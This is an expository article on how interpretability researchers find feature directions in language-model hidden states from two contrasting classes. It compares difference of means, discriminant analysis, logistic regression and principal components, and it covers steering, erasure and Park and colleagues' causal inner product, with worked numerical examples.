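# Features as directions between two contrasting classes in language models

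## What is a feature defined by two contrasting classes?

In research on language models, a feature is a property of a text that researchers look for in the numbers a model computes, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, or whether a statement is true. A common way to find one is to pick two opposing classes of examples, record the model's internal numbers for both, and compute the direction from one class to the other. The researcher then treats that direction as the feature. This method is based on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent features as directions. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

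### From text to hidden states

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word. Most English words are roughly one token each, while the German word "Energieinhalt" takes three. After "so long and thanks for", for example, "all" should get a high probability and "of" a low one (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*).

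The model first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every token's vector, partly by drawing on the vectors of earlier tokens. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. The course notes in Northeastern University's *Week 1* present the hidden states as a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so a ten-token sentence produces more than a million numbers.

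At the top of the stack the model has to turn a hidden state into a prediction. For this it has an unembedding vector for every token in its vocabulary, a list exactly as long as the hidden state. To score a possible next token, the model takes the dot product of the two lists: it multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, write the whole step as

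P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the final hidden state for the text x and γ(y) is the unembedding vector of the word y. It follows that the odds between "queen" and "king" depend only on the dot product of the hidden state with γ("queen") − γ("king"). Differences between vectors therefore do some work in the model before any researcher computes one.

### A worked example

Suppose that hidden states have only two entries, and that those of singular nouns average (1, 2) and those of plural nouns average (4, 3). Subtracting the singular average from the plural average gives (3, 1), the direction from singular to plural. This is the simplest of several ways to compute such a direction. The midpoint between the two averages is (2.5, 2.5).

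A new word at (3.5, 2.5) is at (1, 0) relative to the midpoint, and the dot product of (1, 0) with (3, 1) is +3. This score is positive, so we classify the word as plural. For comparison, the plural average scores +5 and the singular average scores −5.

Dividing the word's score by the length of the direction (√10, or about 3.16) gives its projection, which places it about 0.95 units from the midpoint along the direction. The length of the direction does not affect the classification, because using (6, 2) instead would double every score but leave every word in the same class. Differences perpendicular to the direction do not affect the score. A word at (2.5, 5.5) is far from the first one but also scores +3, because the step between them is perpendicular to (3, 1).

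The rule in this example is a linear probe, a classifier that compares a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries with a threshold. Here the sum is three times the first entry plus the second, and the threshold is 10. Researchers often use a fitting procedure to set the weights. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses logistic regression, which passes the weighted sum through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The probe is separate from the model and does not change it. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), for example, the probe takes the hidden state at the position where the model makes its prediction, possibly from an earlier layer, and the model's weights all keep their released values.

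### Pairs and signs

The two averages depend on which examples are chosen. If the plural nouns were mostly animals and the singular nouns mostly tools, then (3, 1) would be partly a direction from tools to animals. A property that differs between the classes by accident is called a confound. Researchers usually guard against confounds by building the classes from contrast pairs, which are two inputs or words meant to differ only in the feature studied. Examples are "dog" and "dogs", or two sentences from Park and colleagues that begin "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England".

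Two words can differ in more than the feature they are meant to contrast. Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016) point out in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning* that Queen is also a band, so "queen" appears in many contexts where "king" never does, and the difference between their vectors partly reflects rock music as well as gender. Averaging over many pairs reduces the effect of such quirks. When Drozd and colleagues replaced the difference from a single pair with an average over a set of pairs, the accuracy of one set of word vectors on grammatical endings rose from 59.9% to 68.8%.

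A direction also needs a sign, and the choice of sign is a convention. The vector (3, 1) points from singular to plural, and (−3, −1) points the opposite way. With the second vector, the new word scores −3, and a positive score means singular instead of plural. Park and colleagues therefore order the two values of each concept before they define anything else. They write male⇒female, and female⇒male has the opposite sign.

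Some relations, such as "opposite of", have no order. "Possible" and "impossible" are opposites of each other, so a single vector for the relation would have to turn either word into the other when added to it. That vector would have to equal its own negative, and only the zero vector does. For this reason, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, 2025) did not expect vector arithmetic to work for opposites.

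### Where the idea came from

This geometry predates language models. In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that a word's meaning could be a point in space. In 1973, Rumelhart and Abrahamson added that a relation between two words could be the difference between their points. *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (Liu, Marjieh and colleagues, 2026) revisits this account, in which one completes "rat is to pig as goat is to ..." by computing pig − rat + goat and finding the nearest word. The four words form a parallelogram.

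In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found the same pattern in vectors that a neural network had learned from text. King minus queen was similar to man minus woman, so king − man + woman was near queen. These vectors were word embeddings, which are simpler than the hidden states of a current model because each word has the same vector in every sentence. The result was still striking because the network had learned the pattern without gender labels.

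Word embeddings did worse on later analogy tests. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a set of 99,200 analogy questions covering 40 relations, with 50 word pairs for each. Their embeddings from GloVe, a leading method of the time, scored 80.4% on the older benchmark but 28.5% on the new one. The gap is partly explained by the older benchmark's narrow coverage, since countries and their capitals made up more than half of its questions about meaning. The new results also varied widely between relations. Another of their models, built from word counts, got 71% of regular plurals right at its best setting but only 25% of male–female pairs, and it got none of the questions that required adding "-less" to a noun.

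Plurals are a less clear success than they first appear. The standard procedure forbids the three words in the analogy question as answers. Drozd and colleagues recount experiments by Linzen in which accuracy fell to roughly zero when those words were allowed. For plurals, choosing the word nearest to the singular could get 70% right without any arithmetic, because "dogs" is already close to "dog".

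Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) argue in *Analogies minus analogy test* that this is mostly a problem with the test rather than the idea. They split the score of the correct answer into parts and found that the largest part came from the similarity between the question word and its answer, such as Paris and France. The similarity between the two differences, which the test was supposed to measure, contributed much less.

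Fournier and colleagues also pointed out that steps from one class to another can be roughly parallel simply because the classes lie apart. If all country names lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, the step from France to Paris is roughly parallel to the step from China to Beijing, but the step from France to Beijing is also roughly parallel to the step from China to Paris. Parallel steps therefore don't show that the embedding encodes which capital belongs to which country. To test whether it does, they shuffled the pairs and checked whether the true steps were more parallel to one another than the shuffled ones. They were in several standard embeddings, so the regularity is real, although the separation of the classes may explain part of the earlier success.

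We cannot make this distinction from the worked example above, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the two class averages, however we match singulars with plurals. If we pair "dog" with "tables" and "table" with "dogs", the direction is still (3, 1). To find evidence that each noun shifts to its own plural in the same way, we have to look at the pairs one by one.

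Another complication is that hidden states hold much more than word meaning. Feucht and colleagues tried the old arithmetic on Llama-2-7b, a 2023 language model, with examples like Athens − Greece + China = Beijing. With the raw hidden states, the nearest word was correct 47% of the time. Accuracy rose to 80% when they transformed the hidden states using the weights of components that copy word meanings from earlier in a text. A second transformation, from components that copy exact tokens, brought out spelling. The arithmetic worked for noun plurals under both transformations, so this model may represent "plural" both as a meaning and as an added "s".

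### Changing and splitting hidden states

A successful probe shows that a hidden state contains some information, but not that the model uses it. Lee and colleagues complain that the literature often conflates the two. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by intervening on its computation.

Steering means adding a vector to hidden states to change what the model does. In the example, adding (3, 1) to the singular average (1, 2) gives the plural average (4, 3). The experimenter would then check whether the model writes "are" where it would have written "is".

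Erasure removes a direction from hidden states by subtracting each state's component along that direction. Both averages in the example then become (−0.5, 1.5), so no probe can tell them apart. Real hidden states still have thousands of perpendicular directions after erasure. As the glossary of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, erasure removes the information one probe used and leaves whatever the other directions encode.

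A sparse autoencoder, which doesn't need classes, is a second network that learns to split each hidden state into a few components from a large set, without anyone naming the components in advance. The best-known component, found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and turning it up made the model produce text about the bridge. Lee and colleagues observe that features like this one are poorly suited to contrast pairs, since it is hard to say what the opposite of the Golden Gate Bridge would be.

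### Two open questions

Subtracting the average representation of one class of words from that of another always gives a direction, even if the classes are as arbitrary as nouns beginning with A to M and nouns beginning with N to Z. So the first question is whether the model itself treats the feature as two-valued or the researcher imposed the two values. Researchers often do so for convenience. Park and colleagues, for example, restrict themselves to two-valued concepts "for simplicity of exposition". *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) makes a stronger assumption, that each word is a bundle of yes-or-no attributes, and derives the analogy pattern from it. The derivation also explains why the king–queen pattern survives when every male–female pair of that kind is deleted from the training text. This supports the assumption for word embeddings, though other assumptions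 might yield the same pattern.

A model can also represent a different two-way distinction from the one the researcher picked. Lee and colleagues describe a small model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes on its hidden states distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when the probes instead distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's.

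The direction may not mean the same thing outside the two classes that produced it. The vector (3, 1) came from singular and plural nouns, but the same sum also gives a score to "rice", "they", a verb or a comma. A high score for any of these may have nothing to do with grammatical number.

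## How is a direction computed from two classes?

Subtracting one class average from the other, as in the worked example above, is one of four common ways to get a direction from two classes. The others are linear discriminant analysis, logistic regression and the first principal component of pair differences. The four methods can give very different directions for the same hidden states, mostly because they handle variation within each class differently.

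### Difference of means

If μ₊ and μ₋ are the average hidden states of the two classes, the difference of means is

Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋.

The two averages are furthest apart along this direction. The formula leaves out how widely individual examples spread around those averages, and the spread matters for classification.

In a simple example, hidden states have two entries, and plural nouns average (1, 0) while singular nouns average (−1, 0). Within each class, the hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution in which each entry has a variance of 1 and the two entries have a correlation of 0.8. The difference of means is (2, 0), which points in the direction (1, 0). A probe with this direction classifies a noun as plural when its first entry is above zero. Each class average is one standard deviation from that threshold, so the probe classifies about 84% of nouns correctly.

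The second entry averages zero in both classes, but it can explain some of the probe's mistakes. Suppose it tracks how common a noun is, and the model represents commonness along (0.8, 1). A noun that is one unit more common then has a first entry 0.8 higher and a second entry 1 higher. A very common singular noun can therefore have a positive first entry, in which case the probe will misclassify it as plural. We could correct for this by subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first.

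### Linear discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher introduced in 1936, makes this kind of correction for all entries at once. Its direction is

w = Σ⁻¹ Δμ,

where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. This is a table of how much each entry varies, and how much each pair of entries varies together, around the average of each class. The resulting direction maximises

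(w · Δμ)² / (wᵀ Σ w),

which is the squared gap between the two classes' average scores, divided by the variance of the scores within a class. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, note that if both classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, no other score separates them better.

In the example, the rows of Σ are (1, 0.8) and (0.8, 1), and multiplying its inverse by (2, 0) gives a vector proportional to (1, −0.8), about 39 degrees from the difference of means. The class averages still score +1 and −1, but the variance of the scores within each class falls from 1 to 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36. The standard deviation is therefore 0.6, which puts the averages 1.67 standard deviations from the threshold and raises accuracy to about 95%. Accuracy improves because (1, −0.8) is perpendicular to (0.8, 1), so a noun's commonness no longer affects its score.

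However, the same direction works poorly for changing a hidden state. Suppose we start at the singular average, (−1, 0), and move along (1, −0.8) until the score reaches +1, the score of the plural average. This step, about (1.22, −0.98), makes the noun plural but also much rarer, because it lowers the second entry by almost a full standard deviation. Adding (2, 0) instead gives the same score and leaves commonness unchanged.

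Erasure has a similar problem. If we remove the component along (1, −0.8), the two averages remain apart, and a new linear probe can still classify about 68% of nouns correctly. Removing the component along the difference of means, as in the earlier example, prevents any linear probe from telling the classes apart. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues to show that, in general, the difference of means is the only single direction whose removal does this.

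### Separating and translation directions

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, argue that researchers who look for "the direction" of a feature may mean either of two things. One is a separating direction n, which is perpendicular to the boundary between the classes. If x₊ and x₋ are the hidden states of a contrast pair, measured from a point on the boundary, then for every pair

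sign(n · x₊) = −sign(n · x₋).

The other is a translation direction t, along which a hidden state has to move for the model to treat the feature as having the opposite value. For every pair,

x₊ = x₋ + αt,

where the size of the step, α, can differ from pair to pair. Accuracy tests a separating direction, while steering relies on a translation direction.

In our example, n is (1, −0.8) and t is (1, 0). The two would coincide if the model represented commonness at a right angle to number. Because the angle is oblique, variation in commonness also shifts nouns along the number direction, which slants both classes. The best boundary tilts with them, but the step from each singular noun to its plural is still along (1, 0).

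This problem differs from a confound. In the example, plural and singular nouns are equally common on average, but n and t still differ by 39 degrees. A confound would also affect the difference of means, Δμ. When the pairs differ only in the target feature, Δμ is the average step size times t, so it gives the translation direction exactly.

Schouten and Bloem also tried to compute n and t separately without labels. Adding the two members of each pair should cancel the feature, so variance should shrink along n. Subtracting one from the other should double the feature, so variance should grow along t. They turned both ideas into equations, but the two sets had the same solutions, which forces n and t to be equal. They left the problem of separating n from t to future work.

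### The same distinction in brain imaging

Neuroscientists ran into this problem about a decade earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a recording with two channels. Channel one picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and channel two picks up only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the brain signal is to subtract channel two from channel one, which means weights of 1 and −1. Someone who reads these weights as a map of the brain would wrongly conclude that both channels carry the signal equally strongly, which could lead a surgeon to cut in the wrong place.

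Haufe and colleagues call the weights an extraction filter, as opposed to an activation pattern, which shows how strongly the signal appears in each channel. A filter has to pick up the signal and cancel the noise, so its weights depend on both. In another of their examples, one channel has all the information about the class, but discriminant analysis gives twice as much weight to a channel that has none.

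They also show how to get from a filter w back to its pattern a:

a ∝ Σₓ w,

where Σₓ is the covariance of all the data, with both classes pooled. In our example, with equally many singular and plural nouns, the rows of Σₓ are (2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1). Multiplying by (1, −0.8) gives (1.36, 0), which is the direction (1, 0) again. Sadeghi and Becker show that this always happens: the pattern that belongs to the discriminant direction is the difference of means. So the two methods describe the same contrast, one as a filter and the other as a pattern. Brain researchers still use the conversion. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because raw decoder weights can be large at sources that have no relevant signal.

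### Logistic regression

Logistic regression doesn't compute averages or covariances. It models the probability that a noun is plural as

P(plural | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · x + b))),

and searches for the weights w and the offset b that make the labels in the training data as probable as possible. Marks and Tegmark prove that, with unlimited data from two Gaussian classes with the same covariance, it finds the same direction as discriminant analysis. In the example it would settle on (1, −0.8).

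Hidden states have thousands of entries, and researchers often have fewer examples than that. A flat boundary can then usually separate the training examples perfectly, so the fit keeps improving as the weights grow without limit. If training continues, the direction approaches the one with the maximum margin, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest examples. This direction therefore depends on a limited number of borderline examples. Researchers usually add a penalty on large weights, which makes the fit more stable but changes the direction. With two classes of equal size, a very strong penalty brings the direction close to the difference of means.

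Discriminant analysis also breaks down when examples are scarce, because Σ then has no inverse. Sadeghi and Becker use a standard remedy, which is to add a constant λ to every entry on the diagonal of Σ before inverting it:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ.

As λ grows, the correction for covariance gets weaker and the direction turns towards the difference of means. Setting λ to 1 in our example gives (1, −0.4), which is 22 degrees from the difference of means and about 92% accurate. The two methods are thus connected by a continuous range of directions, and the one a paper reports as "the LDA direction" depends on its choice of λ. The same λ can also have very different effects in different models, because their variances differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker found that the average variance per entry was about 0.01 in Llama-3.1-8B and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma-3-12B.

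### The first principal component of pair differences

The three methods so far need to know which class each example belongs to, but not how the examples pair up. Principal component analysis starts from the pairs. For each pair i it takes the difference dᵢ between the two hidden states, subtracts the average difference d̄, and finds the unit vector v that maximises

Σᵢ (v · (dᵢ − d̄))²,

where Σᵢ means a sum over all pairs. This is the direction along which the differences vary most. The vectors v and −v do equally well, so the sign is arbitrary. In Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, labelled examples settle it by majority vote.

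If we always compute plural minus singular, subtracting the average d̄ removes the difference of means. If every noun moved by exactly the same step, nothing would be left to analyse. The method therefore needs steps of varying length, or pairs in mixed order, so that some differences point from singular to plural and others from plural to singular. Mixed order is useful when labels are missing. Schouten and Bloem use pairs in which one text asserts a claim and the other denies it, without labels for whether the claim is true. The component can then be an axis for truth, and labels are needed only to decide which end means true.

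The main risk is that the pairs vary more in something other than the intended feature. Schouten and Bloem tested the method on Llama-2-7b with statements about which country a city is in. When they took hidden states from the answer word, the first component separated true statements from false ones with 99% accuracy. One token later, at the full stop, its accuracy fell to 51%, no better than guessing. The second component reached 97% there, so the information was still present but no longer the largest source of variation.

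Ribeiro and colleagues describe a trade-off between using the first principal component and using the difference of means. The first principal component can lose the feature entirely because it keeps only one axis. The difference of means includes everything that differs between the classes on average, so it retains the feature but mixes it with any confounds.

### When the methods agree

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, states that discriminant analysis and difference of means give the same direction when both classes have the same spherical covariance, meaning that examples vary equally in every direction. The two methods also agree when the shared covariance is not spherical, if Δμ lies along one of the main axes of the within-class variation, as it would in our example if the correlation were zero. Logistic regression then gives the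 same direction too, given enough Gaussian data. So does the first principal component, if the pairs differ only along t and their steps vary in length or sign.

Two methods can find different directions even when both are highly accurate. If the classes are far enough apart, (1, 0) and (1, −0.8) can both classify nearly every example correctly, although they are 39 degrees apart.

### The mass-mean probe

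Marks and Tegmark argued in 2023 that logistic regression, then a common way to find feature directions, was often the wrong choice. They reasoned that an unrelated feature at an oblique angle to the truth direction would tilt logistic regression away from it, as in the commonness example. They suspected that oblique angles were typical, because a model that represents more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all perpendicular.

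Marks and Tegmark's mass-mean probe takes the difference between the class means, Δμ, as the candidate for the direction that represents the feature in the model. The probe multiplies Δμ by the inverse covariance matrix, Σ⁻¹, only to classify new examples from the same distribution as the training data, which amounts to discriminant analysis. On other datasets, Marks and Tegmark used Δμ without this correction.

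They compared the methods on Llama-2 models by adding each direction to the hidden states of false statements and checking whether the model then called them true. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (the model is as confident as it is about true statements). With directions computed from statements about cities and tested on statements about Spanish words, the difference of means scored 0.77 on the 13-billion-parameter model, against 0.13 for logistic regression. This strongly supports their argument, but the gap was small on the 70-billion-parameter model, at 0.58 against 0.55. When they pushed true statements towards false on that model, logistic regression scored higher, at 0.99 against 0.89.

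The broader idea has held up on newer models. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

### Comparisons on current open models

How much the methods' directions differ seems to depend heavily on the classes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares logistic regression with difference of means using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the average similarity was 0.99 on a Llama model and 0.98 on a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 on Llama but only 0.80 on Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. The paper attributes this to honest and dishonest examples overlapping more in the Qwen model, so that rotating the boundary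 improves logistic regression more.

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found almost no agreement. They gave models conflicting instructions from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the user, such as to answer in JSON and to answer in plain English. Their two classes were cases where the model then followed the system prompt and cases where it followed the user. The table shows how accurately each method predicted the outcome at its best layer and token position, with both classes weighted equally.

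| Model | Difference of means | Logistic regression | Discriminant analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% | 89% | 95% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77% | 86% | 93% |

A classifier that used only which instructions clashed and how the prompts phrased them, with no hidden states, reached 80% on Llama. The difference of means barely improved on this baseline, while discriminant analysis improved on it by 17 points.

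The directions were close to perpendicular to one another. On Llama, the average cosine similarity, ignoring sign, was 0.02 between difference of means and discriminant analysis, 0.07 between difference of means and logistic regression, and 0.30 between discriminant analysis and logistic regression. Two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions have an average similarity of about 0.01. The three methods must have produced different boundaries, because a flat boundary has only one perpendicular direction. Balp-Straffon and colleagues, however, describe all three directions as perpendicular to the same boundary.

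This result probably differs from the compassion result because the classes were so mixed. The benchmark covers 41 kinds of conflict, from output language to the use of emojis, with 25 combinations of phrasing for each. This adds variation within the classes, and a method that corrects for it will give a direction far from the difference of means. The studies may also have used different penalty strengths in their logistic regressions.

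Ribeiro and colleagues compared difference of means with the first principal component on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They computed directions from correct and incorrect programs, then used each direction to pick the one correct program out of four. They also varied the prompt, the source of the training examples, and whether they read the last token or averaged over the whole program. Difference of means generally did better on both benchmarks, while the better option for each of the other choices changed from one benchmark to the other. The margin was often modest. In one setting on BigCodeBench, a set of Python tasks that call external libraries, difference of means picked the correct program 65–67% of the time, depending on the model, against 59–63% for the principal component. The source of the training examples mattered far more on that benchmark. Average accuracy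 across settings was 52% with examples from BigCodeBench itself and 22% with a set of synthetic tasks, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

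## When do word pairs share one direction?

All four methods above produce a direction for any two classes, so finding one doesn't show whether the model represents the feature along a single direction. Park and colleagues worked out what would have to be true for a model to do this, and how such a direction would relate to probing and steering. Their theory covers the model's last step, which takes the dot product of the final hidden state λ(x) with each unembedding vector γ(y).

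### Concepts that can change alone

Park and colleagues define a concept as something that can change in isolation. For example, a text can switch from English to French and keep its meaning. Formally, a concept W is a hidden two-valued variable that depends on the context and affects the next word. They also assume that the value can be read from that word, so "king" always means male.

Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values is possible. Gender and English-versus-French are separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be in both French and Russian at once.

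A concept then has a direction γ̄_W among the unembedding vectors if every contrast pair satisfies

γ(y₁) − γ(y₀) = α γ̄_W, with α > 0.

The step size α can vary from pair to pair, but the orientation and sign must stay the same. The theorems' conclusions follow if a model meets this condition, but nothing in the theory guarantees that it does.

Here is a small example in which the condition holds exactly:

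| | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| English | king (0, 0) | queen (1, 0) |
| French | roi (1, 1) | reine (2, 1) |

Both gender pairs differ by (1, 0) and both language pairs differ by (1, 1). The two directions are 45 degrees apart.

### A probe without training

Softmax divides the exponential of every word's score by the same sum, which cancels in the odds of "queen" over "king". Taking logarithms leaves

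log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ · (γ("queen") − γ("king")) = α λ · γ̄_W.

The shared direction is therefore already a linear probe on the final hidden state, with a threshold of zero. If the hidden state is (2, −1), the log-odds of "queen" over "king" and of "reine" over "roi" are both 2, which makes the first word in each pair about 7.4 times as likely as the second.

If French texts were mostly about men, a trained probe could improve its accuracy by treating signs of French as evidence for "male". The direction γ̄_W has no such component, because both words in each pair are in the same language and subtracting one from the other cancels what they share. Park and colleagues suggest that one might see γ̄_W as an ideal probe for this reason. However, it only measures which word the model is about to produce, so it would correctly give a male score to a text about a woman if the next word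 were "king".

### Steering needs another direction

Suppose we want to make the model's next word female. Adding (1, 0) to the hidden state raises the log-odds of both "queen" and "roi" over "king" by 1, so the next word also becomes more likely to be French.

To change gender alone, we need a vector v with

v · γ̄_W > 0 and v · γ̄_Z = 0

for every concept Z that is causally separable from gender. In the example, (1, −1) does this. Park and colleagues prove that adding more of such a vector steadily raises the odds of the target concept and leaves the odds for each separable concept unchanged. The proof is short: after we add cv, the score for Z is λ · γ̄_Z + c(v · γ̄_Z), and the second term is zero. In the terms of the previous section, (1, 0) is the separating direction and (1, −1) is the translation direction.

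Park and colleagues compute v from word pairs because suitable pairs of contexts are hard to find. In principle, we could find v by comparing contexts such as the two sentences about the monarch of England, but the two contexts would have to differ in their predictions about gender and in nothing separable from it. Using word pairs instead requires a way to convert a direction between words into a direction between contexts.

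### Choosing an inner product

The conversion depends on an inner product, which is a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Training gives no particular reason to use the ordinary dot product as that rule, because the model's predictions depend only on dot products between hidden states and unembedding vectors, and many different sets of vectors give the same dot products.

We can see this by subtracting the second entry of each word vector in the table from its first. "King" and "queen" stay at (0, 0) and (1, 0), while "roi" moves to (0, 1) and "reine" to (1, 1). If we also change each hidden state from (a, b) to (a, a + b), its dot product with every word vector stays the same. For example, "reine" scores 2a + b before and after. The model therefore makes the same predictions, but gender and language are now perpendicular instead of 45 degrees apart. In general, any invertible matrix A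 gives an equivalent model if we replace γ with Aγ and λ with A⁻ᵀλ.

Park and colleagues choose an inner product that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular:

γ̄_Wᵀ M γ̄_Z = 0.

They call it a causal inner product. Its main benefit is that Mγ̄_W is the steering vector we were looking for, provided there are enough separable concepts to span the space.

Finding M by measuring thousands of concepts would be impractical, so they make an assumption about the vocabulary. If we draw a word at random, with every word equally likely, learning its value for one concept should tell us little about its value for a separable one. A word being French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption, they can use the inverse of the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors:

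M = Cov(γ)⁻¹.

For the four words in the table, Cov(γ) has rows (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.25), and its inverse has rows (4, −4) and (−4, 8). Multiplying the inverse by (1, 0) gives (4, −4), which points along (1, −1), as expected.

The formula looks like discriminant analysis, which turns a difference between hidden states (a translation direction) into a separating direction. But the formula does the reverse, since it starts from a difference between unembedding vectors, which is already a separating direction, and turns it into a translation direction.

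Gaps in the vocabulary can distort the estimate. If we remove "reine" from the example, the same calculation gives a vector along (2, −1), which raises the odds of French half as much as the odds of female. Even when the assumption holds, it doesn't fully determine M, because one scale per dimension remains free. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these scales beyond taking the simplest option.

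### Tests on Llama-2

Park and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B. They took 22 concepts from the analogy benchmark by Gladkova and colleagues, then added four pairs of languages and a contrast between common and rare synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". They could use only words that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary, which left 63 pairs for noun plurals but only 11 for male–female and 4 for pronouns and their possessives.

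"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested whether word pairs share a direction for each of 27 concepts. It estimated each concept's direction by averaging the vector differences between the words in its pairs. Because a pair tends to align with an average that includes it, the paper left out each pair in turn, recomputed the direction from the rest, and projected the omitted pair's difference onto it. It also projected the differences for 100,000 random word pairs. In 26 of the 27 concepts, the contrast pairs aligned with the direction much better than the random pairs did. The exception was thing-to-part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats".

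I would be cautious about some of the successes, such as thing-to-colour, which has pairs like "ant" and "black". These words differ in more than one attribute, and the pairs may align only because colour words lie in a region of their own, a problem Fournier and colleagues raised about countries and capitals. Comparing the pairs with random pairs from the whole vocabulary doesn't rule this out, but comparing them with shuffled pairs of things and colours would. The same explanation might account for the failure of thing-to-part, since parts such as seats are also things and the two classes have no reason to lie in separate regions.

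The estimated inner product made most pairs of concepts nearly perpendicular, although even random concepts can look nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions. The exceptions are more informative: verb forms overlapped with one another, language pairs overlapped with one another, and capitalisation overlapped with every language pair except French–Spanish. French–Spanish may be different because the two languages have similar capitalisation rules, while German capitalises all nouns.

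The ordinary dot product also did fairly well on Llama-2, which surprised Park and colleagues. It failed most clearly on the contrast between common and rare words, whose direction overlapped with those of many unrelated concepts. On Gemma-2B, the ordinary dot product did not reflect the meaning of the concepts at all, while the causal inner product still did. This supports their view that the ordinary dot product has no special status.

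The directions also worked as probes. The French–Spanish direction, computed from single words, separated French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones. As the theory predicts, the male–female direction did not separate them.

The steering experiment used 15 prompts that the model would normally complete with "king". Adding the male–female steering vector to the final hidden state raised the odds of "queen" relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" relative to "king". Adding the French–Spanish vector changed neither. The table shows the model's most likely next word for three of the prompts as the strength of the male–female vector increases.

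| Prompt | Strength 0 | Strength 0.2 | Strength 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | em (as in "emperor") | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | her | woman |

For "Long live the", the five most likely words at the highest strength were "queen", "Queen", "lady", "woman" and "women". For the monarchy prompt, "queen" never came first.

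### Odds and probabilities

The theorem covers only the odds within a pair, not what happens to other words, so the monarchy result doesn't contradict it. If our example also had the word "friend" at (3, 0), adding (1, −1) to the hidden state would raise the score of "friend" by 3 but that of "queen" by only 1. With enough steering, "friend" would score higher than both "king" and "queen".

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, make this criticism of the earlier work, which three of them co-wrote. They argue that steering should change the target concept while disturbing the model's other probabilities as little as possible. Their method, dual steering, also multiplies a probe direction by an inverse covariance matrix, but it weights each word in the covariance by its current probability and recomputes the matrix after every small step.

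One experiment tested dual steering on Gemma-3-4B by trying to change "maintain" to "maintains" after the prompt "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Adding the probe direction directly shifted much of the probability to unrelated words such as "to" along the way. Dual steering moved the probability straight from the base verbs to their third-person forms.

Direct addition often did much better when the direction was the difference of means between hidden states. This fits the previous section's argument that the difference of means is a translation direction. But direct addition could still reorder the unrelated words, so Park, Nief and colleagues prefer dual steering. Their proof that dual steering causes the least disturbance assumes a perfect probe, which they acknowledge is a strict requirement.

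### Why training might make pairs parallel

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a trained model might have parallel pairs. It uses a simplified model of language in which every concept has two values and each combination of values has its own word. A context determines the values of some concepts and leaves others open. For instance, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender.

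First, suppose the odds of a female word over a male one are the same in every context that leaves gender open, for royals and commoners alike. Then queen − king and woman − man must have the same dot product with the hidden state of every such context, so the two vectors can differ only in directions perpendicular to all those hidden states. The assumption holds if the concepts are independent, but it seems too strict for real text. A history of medieval rulers probably makes a female word less likely than a family memoir does.

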